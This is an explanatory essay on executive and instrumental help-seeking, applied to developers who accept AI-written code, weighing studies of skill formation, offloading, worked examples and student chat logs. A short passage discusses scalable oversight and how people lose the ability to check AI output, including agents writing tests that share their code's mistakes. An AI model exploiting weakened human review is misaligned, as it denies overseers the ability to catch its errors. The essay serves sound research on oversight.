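# Executive and instrumental help-seeking, and whether developers who accept AI-written code without understanding it lose the ability to oversee it

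## The two kinds of help-seeking and the checking of AI-written code

Educational psychologists distinguish executive help-seeking, in which a person wants a task finished, from instrumental help-seeking, in which the person wants to understand enough to finish it and similar tasks alone. Sharon Nelson-Le Gall, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, drew the distinction in 1981 with schoolchildren in mind, and researchers now apply it to people who get code from AI tools. In professional software development, the worry is that a developer who accepts code without understanding it may also be the only person who checks it before it goes into use.

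### Nelson-Le Gall's distinction

Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, proposed looking at what students wanted help for. Psychologists had long treated asking for help as a weakness. Early studies of personality saw it as a sign of dependence, and later ones focused on embarrassment and lost self-esteem. She objected that this work ignored the harm of not asking. A child who struggles on alone to avoid looking like a failure may seem persistent and still learn very little.

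In her definition, help-seeking is executive when the student intends "to have someone else solve a problem or attain a goal" on the student's behalf. Such a student cares more about the product than the process, and so prefers direct help and ready-made solutions. Help-seeking is instrumental when the student wants to learn how to reach the solution and asks only for the amount and type of help needed for that, such as a hint or an explanation. Students who are good at instrumental help-seeking also turn down help when they can manage without it.

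This idea rests on a theory of learning that Nelson-Le Gall took from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In this theory, a child first solves problems with an adult who plans the work, monitors it and judges the result. The child gradually takes over these tasks, and instrumental help-seeking is one way this happens. Learning to judge results matters more for a developer with an AI tool than it did for a child with a worksheet, because the developer's remaining job may be mostly judging results.

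Nelson-Le Gall accepted that some problems call for executive help. She saw the danger in continuing to rely on others for more help than one needs. She discussed adults as well as children, with examples such as the new employee who asks colleagues how things work and the apprentice whose mentor plans, monitors and corrects the work.

Later researchers renamed both kinds. Wosnitza, Labitzke and colleagues (2014), in *Consistently inconsistent*, contrast "highly dependent" help-seeking with the "adaptive" kind. They explain that a learner who gets the correct answer can complete the assignment at once, but is just as dependent when a similar difficulty comes up. *Dispositional differences in seeking autonomy- or dependency-oriented help* uses the labels in its title for the same pair. Rutherford, Botello and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Within- and Between-Students Antecedents to Help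 Seeking*, use the terms adaptive and expedient help-seeking, and add an avoidant type.

Renaming instrumental help-seeking "adaptive" replaced a mostly descriptive term with an evaluative one. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) even classes all executive help-seeking as non-adaptive, which leaves out Nelson-Le Gall's concession. The omission may not matter much in a classroom, where assignments are set so that students learn from them. But an employer usually wants the program itself, and a developer who needs a script to rename four hundred files once has little reason to study how it works.

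### The same words can serve either purpose

Suppose a developer maintains an online shop. One function averages a product's customer ratings. It crashes on any product with no ratings because it divides the total by the number of ratings, which is zero.

One option is the simplest form of executive help-seeking. She pastes the function and the error message into an AI tool, asks for a fix, and copies the answer into the program. The tool has added a line that returns zero when the list is empty. The crash stops and she moves on.

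She can instead seek instrumental help by asking why the function fails, reading the explanation, and writing the fix herself. To write it, she has to decide what the average should be when a product has no ratings. She will probably see that zero is a bad choice, because the shop would then show every new product as its lowest-rated.

Or she can paste in the ready-made fix and only then ask why it returns zero, which other parts of the program use this number, and whether it would be better to return no value and let the page show "not yet rated". She keeps asking until she can either defend the line or replace it.

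A developer who gets a complete fix and then questions it has received the same answer as one who wanted only the fix, so we can't tell from the answer which kind of help she was seeking. She also doesn't fit neatly into the original definition, which combines purpose and amount of help. These normally go together, but her purpose is instrumental and she took more help than she strictly needed. Purpose seems the better guide, because Nelson-Le Gall limited the amount of help so that the learner could go on alone, and a developer who questions the fix thoroughly enough can also do that.

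Two developers behaved this way in the randomized experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which participants learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. Shen and Tamkin sorted the participants who had AI by how they used it. These two generated the code first and then asked follow-up questions about it, while four others simply delegated the work. Anthropic, the AI company behind the experiment, wrote in its summary that the two approaches looked "nearly the same" apart from the questions. The two who asked questions scored far higher than the four on the quiz that followed. A result from two people can't establish that the questions caused the higher scores, but an observer who stopped watching once the code was in place would have put all six in one group.

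A request that sounds instrumental can also be executive. A developer can ask "Why does this crash?" expecting the chat tool to add corrected code beneath its explanation, as such tools often do, then skip the explanation and copy the code.

Anyone who studies help-seeking from written records therefore has to infer purpose from words. Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Vibe Coding*, did this for the messages that undergraduates sent to an AI assistant during a university course on artificial intelligence, and found more questioning among the students with the best grades. They count a message as instrumental if it contains a question or asks for clarification, even if the student also pastes in code or an error. They count a message as executive if it contains an error and no question, or if it only gives an instruction or pastes in the assignment. They classify each message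 separately, although they also analyse the order of the messages. The shop developer who pastes an error, takes the fix and then asks questions about it would appear in such data as one executive request and several instrumental ones. This is a reasonable way to count messages, but a weaker guide to what she was trying to do.

### How developers get code from AI, and how they check it

AI coding tools come in three types, which differ in how much of the code the developer sees. Code completion suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines as the developer types in the editor, and a keystroke accepts them. A chat assistant answers questions and supplies code that the developer places in the program, so the developer must at least work out where it belongs. A coding agent edits the files and runs commands itself. If told to "stop the product page from crashing", it can search the project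 for the cause, change several files, run the program, read any new error and try again. The developer instructs the agent, reviews what it did and approves the outcome, possibly without opening any of the files.

Agents have spread quickly. In *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 37% of respondents used AI agents daily at work in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Respondents estimated that, on average, agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they had written about 27% themselves without AI. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, and Anthropic's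 Claude writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The survey figures are developers' own estimates, and Google and Anthropic sell AI coding tools, but nobody disputes that AI is writing a growing share of code.

At Google, human developers review the generated code. There are several ways to check such code, and the faulty repair in the shop shows what each can miss. The easiest is to run the program. The developer opens the page for an unrated product, it loads, and the bug appears to be gone. Next come tests, which are small programs that call a function with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The faulty repair will pass a test that only checks whether the function still crashes on an empty list. It will fail a test that expects "no value", but only someone who had already thought about what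 an empty list means would write that test. If the agent writes the tests as well as the code, it can build the same mistaken assumption into both.

The remaining way to check the code is to read it. Version-control software, which keeps the history of a program, can display a change as a list of lines removed and lines added. Code review means reading a proposed change and deciding whether to accept it. In many teams, a colleague of the author does this, and the change enters the shared version of the program once the colleague approves it. With a coding agent, the person who gave the instruction is often the first reviewer and sometimes the only one. A reviewer who reads "if there are no ratings, return zero" will reject the change if they remember that the shop sorts products by average rating, but will accept it if they think only of the crash.

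Oversight ability here means the ability to notice that AI output is wrong or unwanted, to say why, and to correct or reject it. A developer can approve code without doing any of this. The quiz Anthropic designed for its experiment covered three parts of the ability: debugging (detecting that code is incorrect and finding out why), code reading (verifying what code does before anyone deploys it), and conceptual understanding (knowing the ideas behind a library well enough to judge whether code uses it as its makers intended). The quiz gave less weight to writing code, since remembering exact syntax matters less when a tool can supply it. On this view, a developer could lose some fluency in writing code and still oversee it well.

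AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not reliably judge unaided. In one such method, a second AI system critiques the first one's output. In another, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human, whose judgement still affects the result. People usually say these methods are needed because AI is becoming more capable. If developers also become worse at judging code, the gap between what AI can produce and what people can check will widen further, and it will include work that those developers, or their predecessors, could once have checked unaided.

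### Three different harms

Whether developers lose the ability to oversee AI by accepting code they don't understand is three questions, each about a different harm. A study that answers one may provide no evidence on the others.

One harm is that a developer never forms a skill, meaning an ability that carries over to new tasks. Beginners are most at risk, along with experienced developers who are new to a language or a library. The shop developer who pastes the fix, for example, may never pick up the habit of asking what a function should do with an empty list. To find out whether AI use has this effect, researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone new problems. Random assignment matters because people who choose to ask questions may already know more than people who don't. As Nelson-Le Gall observed, to seek help well, a person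 must "know enough to know what is not known". Surveys and chat logs record what people chose to do, so they can show that questioners get better results, but not that the questioning caused them. A quiz straight after the task measures what people learned in that hour, and only a later test can show whether they retained it.

Not understanding a particular piece of code is a separate problem, and it can affect experts as easily as novices. Code comprehension means knowing what a given piece of code does and how it would behave if someone changed it. A developer with twenty years' experience who has never opened the ratings function does not comprehend it, but might after an hour's reading. Researchers can test comprehension by having some people write a program with AI and others write it by hand, then questioning both groups about the program or asking them to modify it without assistance.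 They can also plant an error in the code and record who finds it.

Skill decay, the weakening of an existing ability through lack of practice, is the hardest of the three to study. It takes time, so an afternoon's experiment cannot detect it, and measuring it requires a baseline from before the decline. The best design would test experienced developers without AI, follow them through months or years of heavy use, and test them again without AI, alongside a comparison group that had kept practising. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers, a larger share than among juniors, generate more than 80% of their code with agents, so there are many candidates for such a study. Fields that automated earlier, such as aviation, have had longer to show such effects.

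These harms are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same mistake. If, after a year with a coding agent, the shop developer approves the line that returns zero, she may never have learned to look for such faults, she may not have known that the shop sorts products by this number, or she may have lost a skill she had a year ago. She may also have been able to catch the fault but not looked. One way to narrow this down is to give her a different program, equally new to her and to a comparison group, with time and a reason to read it closely. If she finds similar faults there, her skill is intact, and she missed the first one because she didn't know the shop's code well enough or wasn't paying attention. If she misses them, she may have lost the skill or never had it, and only a test from a year earlier could show which.

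## Arguments for and against a loss of oversight ability

The argument that executive help-seeking causes a loss of oversight ability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To check code, a developer has to understand it.
2. Developers gain that understanding largely by writing and debugging code.
3. Executive help-seeking removes that practice.
4. So developers who rely on it get worse at checking what AI produces.

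Lisanne Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial operators in "Ironies of automation" (1983). With AI-written code, people disagree most about the second premise and about whether the conclusion still matters if developers no longer need to read code.

### How much understanding a checker needs

People need some idea of what correct code would look like to notice that code is wrong, so a reviewer who thinks only of the crash approves the shop's faulty fix.

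But checking code may require a different understanding from writing it. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones reported on a compiler (a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run) written by a language model. A few basic tests suggested that at least one of its optimizations, steps meant to improve the translated program, did nothing, although the source contained code that supposedly performed it. Jones remarked that discovering this takes very different skills from writing the algorithm.

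The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A checker has to know what the code is supposed to do and how to find out whether it does, but may not need to be able to write it. However, oversight ability also includes explaining and correcting errors, and someone who finds that an optimization does nothing still needs to know a good deal about compilers to fix it.

### What people learn by producing the work themselves

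Suppose the shop developer writes the ratings function herself and forgets about products with no ratings. The page crashes, she traces the crash to the division, and afterwards she is more likely to ask what a function should do with an empty list. She learns this because she expected the code to work and found out where her thinking went wrong. If an AI tool makes the same mistake, correcting it teaches her less about her own thinking. If she approves the line that returns zero and no customer complains, she gets no feedback.

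People also remember what they produce better than what they read. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave 24 psychology students 100 cards with pairs of related words. One group read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". The other saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to come up with "fast", knowing the answer was a synonym. Everyone said both words aloud. When the students later had to pick the words they had met from sets of three, those who had generated them recognised more and were more confident. The advantage appeared in all five experiments, and warning people about the memory test did not change it in the two experiments that tested this.

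In the third experiment, each participant generated some words and read others. They remembered the words they generated better, but they remembered the cues for those words no better than the cues in the pairs they had only read. By analogy, a developer who writes a careful prompt and skims the result should remember the prompt better than the code.

Applying the generation effect to code is a stretch from experiments on lists of single words. Those experiments also tested memory for particular items, which is closer to understanding a given piece of code than to a skill that carries over to new programs. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* extended the finding to arithmetic, but multiplication also depends partly on remembering answers. The generation effect gives good reason to expect developers to know AI-written code less well than their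 own, but it is weaker evidence that they will become worse at judging code in general.

### Offloading, and the loop from low skill to more reliance

Executive help-seeking is an extreme case of cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as using physical action to change the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone.

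Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured how relying on an external source instead of memory affects performance and later recall. Participants copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorise several pictures at once or keep looking back. Half had to wait two seconds whenever they reopened the original. Those who had to wait looked back less and did worse at the copying, but remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test at the end.

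When people could choose how much to offload, offloading still impaired their memory even if they were told about the test in advance. In a further experiment, people who had to offload as much as possible almost completely made up for this impairment when they knew a test was coming. This fits the idea that the purpose of taking help matters as well as the amount. The result may not carry over fully to AI tools, because everyone in the experiment still had to look at each picture and put it in place, whereas a developer can accept three hundred lines of code without looking at any of them.

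These are effects on memory within a single session. A loss of oversight ability would take much longer, and the usual explanation for it is a loop: people who rely on AI practise less, so their skill falls, so the AI's work looks better by comparison, so they rely on it more. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turned this loop into equations. Let *s* be a person's skill, *a* the AI's skill and *p* the share of tasks the person delegates, all between 0 and 1. Then:

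rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

rate of change of *p* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, people gain skill from the tasks they do themselves and lose it through the tasks they delegate. They gain more the further they are from perfect, and Δ sets how strongly skill decays. In the second equation, people delegate more whenever the AI performs better than they do, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

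If *p* stays fixed, skill settles at a single level. If people adjust *p* to what they observe, they end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation, depending on where they start. With Δ at 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in their figures, and AI skill at 0.5, a person who starts with the same skill as the AI moves towards zero skill if they initially delegate more than a third of their tasks. If the AI's skill and the person's starting skill are both 0.8, the threshold is one ninth. For any given person, a better AI makes complete loss of skill more likely, and performance can improve for a while before it falls.

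Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to data, and different assumptions can produce very different results. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) also models a loop with a tipping point, but it predicts that people who do 20% of their tasks without AI will keep most of their capability. With Δ again at 2, Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation predicts that the same 20% leaves a person with about a ninth of full skill, so an employer couldn't base a practice quota on either figure.

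There is evidence for one link in the loop, from lower ability to more offloading. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, cite research in which people with lower ability and confidence offloaded more, and in which people who had been allowed to offload later offloaded more. *Offloading items from memory* describes similar results for short-term memory. The link from offloading back to lower ability is much less certain. Florean and colleagues call concerns about long-term harm "mainly speculative" and note that some well-known findings on short-term harms have not always replicated. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) argues for such a loop but acknowledges that no study following people over time has tested all of it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that surveys linking heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking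 at one point in time do not establish that anyone's skill declined.

### Learning from finished solutions

Research on worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions, gives good reason to doubt that people have to produce work to understand it. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile. The usual explanation is that working memory is limited, and a beginner solving a problem uses most of it to search for the next step, with little left for noticing why a step works.

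People who already know the material don't need this help, and it can get in their way. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did about 0.5 standard deviations better with more support, while those who already knew a lot did about 0.4 better with less.

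If the expertise reversal effect applies to programming, beginners might gain from studying complete AI solutions, and experts would learn more by writing the code themselves. But the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" here means knowledge of a specific task rather than high-level professional expertise. A developer with twenty years' experience is a novice with a library she has never used, and could reasonably start with the AI's solution. The research also measured how people learn new material, so it doesn't show how much practice an expert needs to keep a skill she already has.

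Worked examples help only people who study them. *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures* (2026) cites a 1989 study by Chi and colleagues, in which the more successful learners explained to themselves how each step followed from general principles. *A Review of Worked Examples in Programming Activities* (Muldner et al., 2022) found that the results in programming depend heavily on what students do with an example, such as tracing it or predicting what it will do. In the mathematics meta-analysis, however, worked examples helped less when they came with prompts to explain the steps. Perhaps good learners explain the steps anyway, and the prompts only give the others more to do.

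This research supports accepting a complete fix only if the developer then questions it, much as some students using tutoring software treat the final hint, which gives the answer, as a worked example. AI-written code also lacks two safeguards that worked examples have in teaching. Teachers choose examples that are correct or that contain errors for a reason, and they normally follow them with practice.

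Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, tested the second premise more directly, with 220 students in a university algorithms course. Each of six homework assignments had four exercises, and everyone solved the first three. For the last and hardest, one group solved the problem themselves, while the other gave it to ChatGPT and looked for errors in its answer. The researchers had picked problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong. The groups swapped halfway through the course.

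Dickey and colleagues found no significant difference between students who evaluated answers and those who solved the problems themselves on the midterm, the final exam or the exam questions that resembled the homework. This counts against the view that people learn only by solving problems themselves, but only weakly, because the difference in treatment was small. The fourth exercise carried 10 of the 100 points, everyone practised on the other three, and both groups had done both kinds of work by the final exam. The evaluators also earned marks for looking for errors in answers they had good reason to distrust, so they are a poor stand-in for developers who approve code because it seems to run.

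The third premise is nearly true by definition for any single task, because someone who delegates the whole task does not practise it. Over a year, whether the premise holds depends on what people delegate, and they can learn to choose better. In the experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who used an AI assistant and received feedback intended to help them decide what to delegate scored close to people who had worked without AI on a later unaided test.

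### Whether developers still need to read code

Some developers accept that they are losing the ability to write code but think it matters little, because their skill is moving to specification (deciding what a program should do) and design (deciding how its parts fit together). Malouf (2026), in *Stack Underflow*, describes this shift unhappily. He has been coding for over a decade, works at a large technology company and hands much of his work to an AI agent. He writes that when he took a coding test, "the high-level architectural know-how was still there ..." He could have taught the solution to someone else, but he could not write it.

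Malouf sees this as deskilling. An optimist could reply that he kept the part of his skill that oversight needs. The coding test can't show which view is right, because it didn't require him to find faults in someone else's code. He also built up his architectural knowledge during years of writing programs by hand, so his case doesn't show whether a developer who starts with agents will acquire it.

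The optimists point out that developers already trust a lot of code they never read. Hardly anyone inspects what a compiler produces. Most programs use libraries, ready-made code by other people, which developers often know only through the documentation. Mechanical Orchard's *trust llms as compilers* describes people who treat AI-written code this way. The programmer Steve Yegge says he has never looked at the code of Beads, his 225,000-line program, which tens of thousands of people use every day. The library whenwords contains no code, only specifications and tests from which an AI tool can write the code.

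The usual reply to the comparison with compilers is that language models don't follow a fixed specification. *I still care about the code* (2025), by a technologist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, objects that language models, unlike compilers, don't turn structured input into repeatable output. *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive* (2026) adds that even with the model's randomness set to zero, a small change to the prompt or an update by the provider can produce different code. It also notes that no specification settles what a model should do when asked to "gracefully handle rate limits".

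The complaint about repeatability is the weaker part of this reply, because teams normally keep the code a model has written, and that code stays the same even if the model would write something different next time. Repeatability matters mainly for projects like whenwords, where each user may get a different version.

The missing specification is a more serious problem. A perfectly repeatable model told to stop the product page from crashing might always write code that gives unrated products an average of zero. The request doesn't say what the average should be, so somebody has to notice that zero was a choice and decide whether it was a good one. Existing code can also leave such choices open. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, considers translating a program from C into Python when an addition might exceed the largest number that C can store.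 Python produces a larger number, and none of the leading models at the time identified the difference. A correct translation depends on what the original programmer expected to happen, which the code may not record.

Specifications are also only part of why people trust compilers. *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* recalls a time when programmers sometimes suspected the compiler of causing a bug, and were occasionally right. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, describes dependable compilers as the product of a software community. People can come to have some trust in AI-written code in this way too. Beads has many users who will notice when it breaks, but a fix that an agent wrote for one online shop a minute ago has not been used by anyone yet.

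The reply fails completely where a developer can state the requirements in a formal language and have a program such as Lean check a proof that the code meets them. Nobody then needs to read the code to confirm that it does. Someone still has to make sure that the requirements describe what the shop wants, and *The Specification Spectrum* warns against expecting total certainty from Lean on large systems. For most everyday code, which has neither a formal specification nor thousands of users, reading it is still one of the main ways to discover what the request left undecided.

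### A simple model of catching errors

The argument so far has treated oversight as an ability, but a developer who has the ability may not use it. A simple model separates the two:

chance of catching an error = chance of inspecting the relevant code × chance of recognising the error when inspecting it

The model is only an illustration, and all the numbers in the table are invented.

| Reviewer | Inspects the relevant code | Recognises the error when inspecting | Errors caught out of 100 |
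|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 90% | 80% | 72 |
| Careful novice | 90% | 30% | 27 |
| Expert who approves unread | 10% | 80% | 8 |

The expert who approves most code unread catches fewer errors than the novice, although she has lost no skill. If she inspects 10% of the code and recognizes 80% of the errors in it, she catches eight of every 100 errors. Training would help her little, since raising her recognition rate to 95% would increase her catch only to between nine and ten. If she went back to inspecting 90% of the code, she would catch 72 without any training.

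The novice, by contrast, would gain more from learning to recognise errors than from inspecting more code. He would catch 30 errors instead of 27 if he inspected everything, but 72 if he learned to recognise as many as the expert. Similarly, if an expert's recognition rate has fallen from 80% to 30% through lack of practice, a stricter rule about reading every change won't help her much, because she already reads nearly all of them.

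If reviewers have become less diligent, their work needs to change, for example through smaller batches of code, more time for review and clear responsibility for what goes wrong. Responsibility probably matters a good deal, since *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites evidence that people are especially prone to accept a machine's errors when they are not individually accountable. If reviewers have lost skill, they need practice. They can also fail to recognize errors because of cognitive debt, which means they don't know the particular program well enough, and then they need to study it.

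AI may make developers both less likely to check code and less likely to recognise errors in it. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that people check less because they tend to trust automated systems too much, and that errors are harder to recognise because language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is faulty. Checking and skill also affect each other. A skilled reviewer knows which parts of a change deserve attention, and a reviewer who has stopped reading code may eventually lose their skill. Regaining it would take months of practice, whereas a manager could fix a lack of checking in a week.

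Tests catch some errors whether or not anyone reads the code. If they catch a share *t*, the total becomes:

share of errors caught = *t* + (1 − *t*) × chance of inspecting × chance of recognising

With tests that catch 60% of errors, a careful expert and the tests catch about 89 out of 100 errors. A careful novice with the same tests catches about 71, and an expert who approves the code without reading it catches about 63. Good tests make the differences between reviewers much smaller, which is a point in favour of people who don't read their code.

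These totals are probably too high, because they don't account for the remaining errors being harder to recognise than the ones tests catch. Tests tend to catch obvious errors, such as crashes. If the careful expert recognises only half of the remaining errors, her total falls from 89 to 78. And if an agent has built the same mistake into both the code and its tests, the tests can pass and give the developer less reason to check the code.

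## Student surveys, tutoring-software logs and AI chat logs

Students who say they ask for explanations tend to get better grades than students who say they ask for answers. The pattern is less consistent in tutoring-software logs and AI chat logs, which record what students actually do. In nearly all of these studies, students chose how to ask, so the difference in grades may arise because better students ask for more explanations.

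### The steps in seeking help

Nelson-Le Gall described help-seeking as a series of steps. A student has to notice that she needs help, decide to ask, settle on the kind of help she wants, choose someone who can give it, get that person to cooperate, and then judge whether the help was good.

In one study, Nelson-Le Gall had third and fifth graders (aged about eight and ten) give a tentative answer, ask for help if they wanted it, and then give a final answer. The two grades got about the same number of tentative answers right, but the fifth graders asked for help more often when they needed it and finished with fewer wrong answers. They also more strongly preferred hints and explanations to bare answers. High-ability children preferred hints and explanations too, while low-ability children, especially boys, showed no such preference.

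An AI chat assistant nearly eliminates several of these steps. It is always available, students don't have to persuade it to help, and no classmate sees the question. It does much less to help people notice that they need help or judge the help they receive. The shop developer whose product page has stopped crashing sees no sign of a problem, so nothing prompts her to ask why the fix returns zero.

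### What the questionnaires measure

Most researchers measure help-seeking by having students rate statements about themselves. The scale in *Shyness and Learning Adjustment in Senior High School Students* has 19 statements about mathematics, each rated from 1 to 5. One statement about executive help-seeking is "I copy someone else's answer when I can't solve a mathematical problem." Students also rate how true it is that they ask a teacher or classmate for advice when they don't understand what a problem means (instrumental help-seeking), and that they would rather write down an answer than ask anyone (avoidance).

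*Academic help seeking behavior as a mediator*, a study of primary-school pupils, uses a similar scale, derived from a questionnaire for students on a computing course. Of its 17 statements, five are about instrumental help-seeking, five about executive help-seeking and seven about avoiding help. Another common questionnaire, by the psychologist Stuart Karabenick, also covers "threat", the worry that asking for help will damage one's self-esteem.

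These statements describe when students seek help and what they do, more than why. A student who asks the teacher what a problem means may hope the teacher will solve it. Another who copies an answer when stuck, then spends half an hour working out why it is right, would still score as an executive help-seeker. Students may also be reluctant to admit to copying. These problems may help explain why *Help-Seeking in an Academic Context*, a review of 25 articles, found no consensus on how help-seeking divides into parts.

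### Help-seeking and grades

The largest summary of this research, *Academic Help-Seeking and Achievement of Postsecondary Students* (Fong, Gonzales and colleagues, 2023), covers 108 studies with 37,941 college and university students. It compared what students said about their help-seeking with their grades and test scores. Students who said they sought help when they needed it did slightly better, but the average correlation was very small.

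The kind of help mattered more. Executive help-seeking correlated with lower achievement, and instrumental help-seeking with higher achievement. Fong and colleagues describe these correlations as small to moderate. Asking an instructor or other campus staff, which they call formal help-seeking, also correlated with higher achievement. Psychologists usually call a correlation of 0.1 small and 0.3 moderate. Even at 0.3, differences in help-seeking would account for only 9% of the variation in achievement.

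In earlier classroom research described by Nelson-Le Gall, Noreen Webb studied junior-high and high-school students learning in small groups. Students who received explanations from classmates tended to learn the task better, while those who received only a restated solution or no reply tended to do worse. Other researchers found that second and third graders who received bare answers also had lower achievement, but receiving explanations made no difference, possibly because seven-year-olds are not very good at explaining things.

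A correlation between help-seeking habits and grades can't show that the habits cause the grades. Poor grades may also lead to copying, since a student who is failing a course has more reason to copy than one who finds it easy. In an article for Texas State University, *TXST study examines how students seek academic support*, Gordon (2023) quotes Fong as saying that if students continue to seek help "the results will compound". That prediction may be true, but the correlation can't support it.

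### Students who click through to the answer

Tutoring software let researchers see what students do with help. Vincent Aleven, Kenneth Koedinger and their colleagues used the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, in which students solve problems one step at a time and can ask for hints at each step. The early hints are general, but the last one gives the answer, which the student only has to type in.

In *The Help Tutor*, Roll, Aleven and McLaren cite a 2006 study in which 30% of students' actions were rapid requests for successive hints, with too little time between them to read each one. Researchers called this "clicking through hints" and classed it as help abuse. Students who do this are skipping to the answer, which makes it one of the clearest forms of executive help-seeking that logs can record.

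But some of these students may have wanted a worked example. In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) proposed that students could learn from the last hint if they stopped to explain it to themselves. They tested this on the logs of 39 students who had used the geometry tutor.

The logs contained the times of clicks and answers, but no record of what anyone was thinking. Shih and colleagues therefore had to estimate how long each student thought about a final hint. A student might think about it before typing the answer or afterwards, while the next step was already on the screen, so they added the two together:

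hint time = (time from hint to answer − typing time) + (time on the next step − usual time on such a step)

The "usual time" comes from steps that followed one the student had solved without a final hint. Suppose a student typically enters the answer eight seconds after seeing the final hint, and typing takes one of those seconds, leaving seven. She then spends 12 seconds on the next step, three more than her usual nine. Her hint time is seven plus three, or ten seconds. Shih and colleagues used medians throughout so that a long absence (the longest gap in the logs was over 25 minutes) would not distort the estimate.

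Among 18 students who used the ordinary version of the tutor, hint time correlated at 0.53 with final test scores and at 0.48 with improvement since the first test. Total time spent working correlated at −0.10 with final scores, so the result doesn't simply reflect students who worked longer. The correlations were somewhat weaker, at 0.38 and 0.41, among 19 students who used a version that made them justify each correct answer by naming a theorem. Having to give reasons didn't make them pause over final hints any longer as the course went on.

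The groups are tiny, and with 18 students, a correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Still, the finding is evidence against any rule that taking the answer is bad in itself. If two students each click through to the final hint in three seconds, and one copies it while the other works out where it came from, a measure based on clicks would count both as abusing the help.

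A developer who accepts a complete fix and then questions it has a harder job than the geometry students. The tutor's final hint was always correct and covered a single step, whereas an AI tool may supply three hundred lines with a mistake in one of them, and a developer can check very little of that in ten seconds.

### What students asked an AI assistant

Rinja and colleagues looked for the two kinds of help-seeking in "vibe coding", in which people create programs by describing what they want to an AI system in ordinary language. Their data came from 110 undergraduates taking an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in spring 2025. The students could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as much as they liked, and they sent it 9,709 prompts in 1,213 chats.

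The researchers first labelled each prompt by whether it contained a question, an instruction, pasted assignment text, code, an error, or results from running a program. A prompt could have several labels. The researchers then used a set of rules to assign each prompt one of four types.

| Type | Rule | Counted as | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire | A question, with no code, assignment text, results or error | Instrumental | 2,571 |
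| Integrate | A question together with at least one of these | Instrumental | 911 |
| Debug | An error, with no question | Executive | 600 |
| Delegate | An instruction, code, assignment text or results, with no question and no error | Executive | 5,504 |

The counts for each type add up to slightly fewer than the total number of prompts. Of the prompts with a type, 57% were Delegate, and almost two thirds were executive.

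Rinja and colleagues also classified the assistant's replies. An "executor" reply gives a ready-made solution without commenting on the student's work, and a "tutor" reply gives explanations, instructions or examples without solving the task. They then compared the top and bottom quarters of students by grade.

Students in the top quarter asked more questions and received more tutoring. A question followed by a tutor reply and another question made up 5.6% of their three-message sequences, compared with 3.6% in the bottom quarter. Students in the bottom quarter more often delegated, received a ready-made solution and delegated again (10.7% of sequences, compared with 8.8%). They were also ten percentage points more likely to respond to a tutor reply by delegating. Students with low grades more often pasted in assignment text, received a solution and pasted in more, although this was rare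 in both groups.

These differences are statistically significant, but most are small. The top students also went through the cycle of delegating and receiving a solution more often (413 times) than the cycle of asking and receiving tutoring (261 times). The weaker students still did fairly well, with an average grade of 86% in the bottom quarter, compared with 96% in the top quarter.

The top students also used the assistant much more, sending about 100 prompts each, compared with about 53 in the bottom quarter. If relying on AI were harmful regardless of how people used it, one would expect the top students to use it less. On average, students with high grades probably delegated more tasks in total than those with low grades, and also asked more questions.

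### Whether the type of prompt predicted grades

When Rinja and colleagues analyzed all 110 students instead of only the two extremes, the types of prompt and reply did not predict grades (*p* = 0.44), and their statistical model explained essentially none of the variation. This result fits poorly with their conclusion that weaker students relied on executive help-seeking while stronger ones asked questions.

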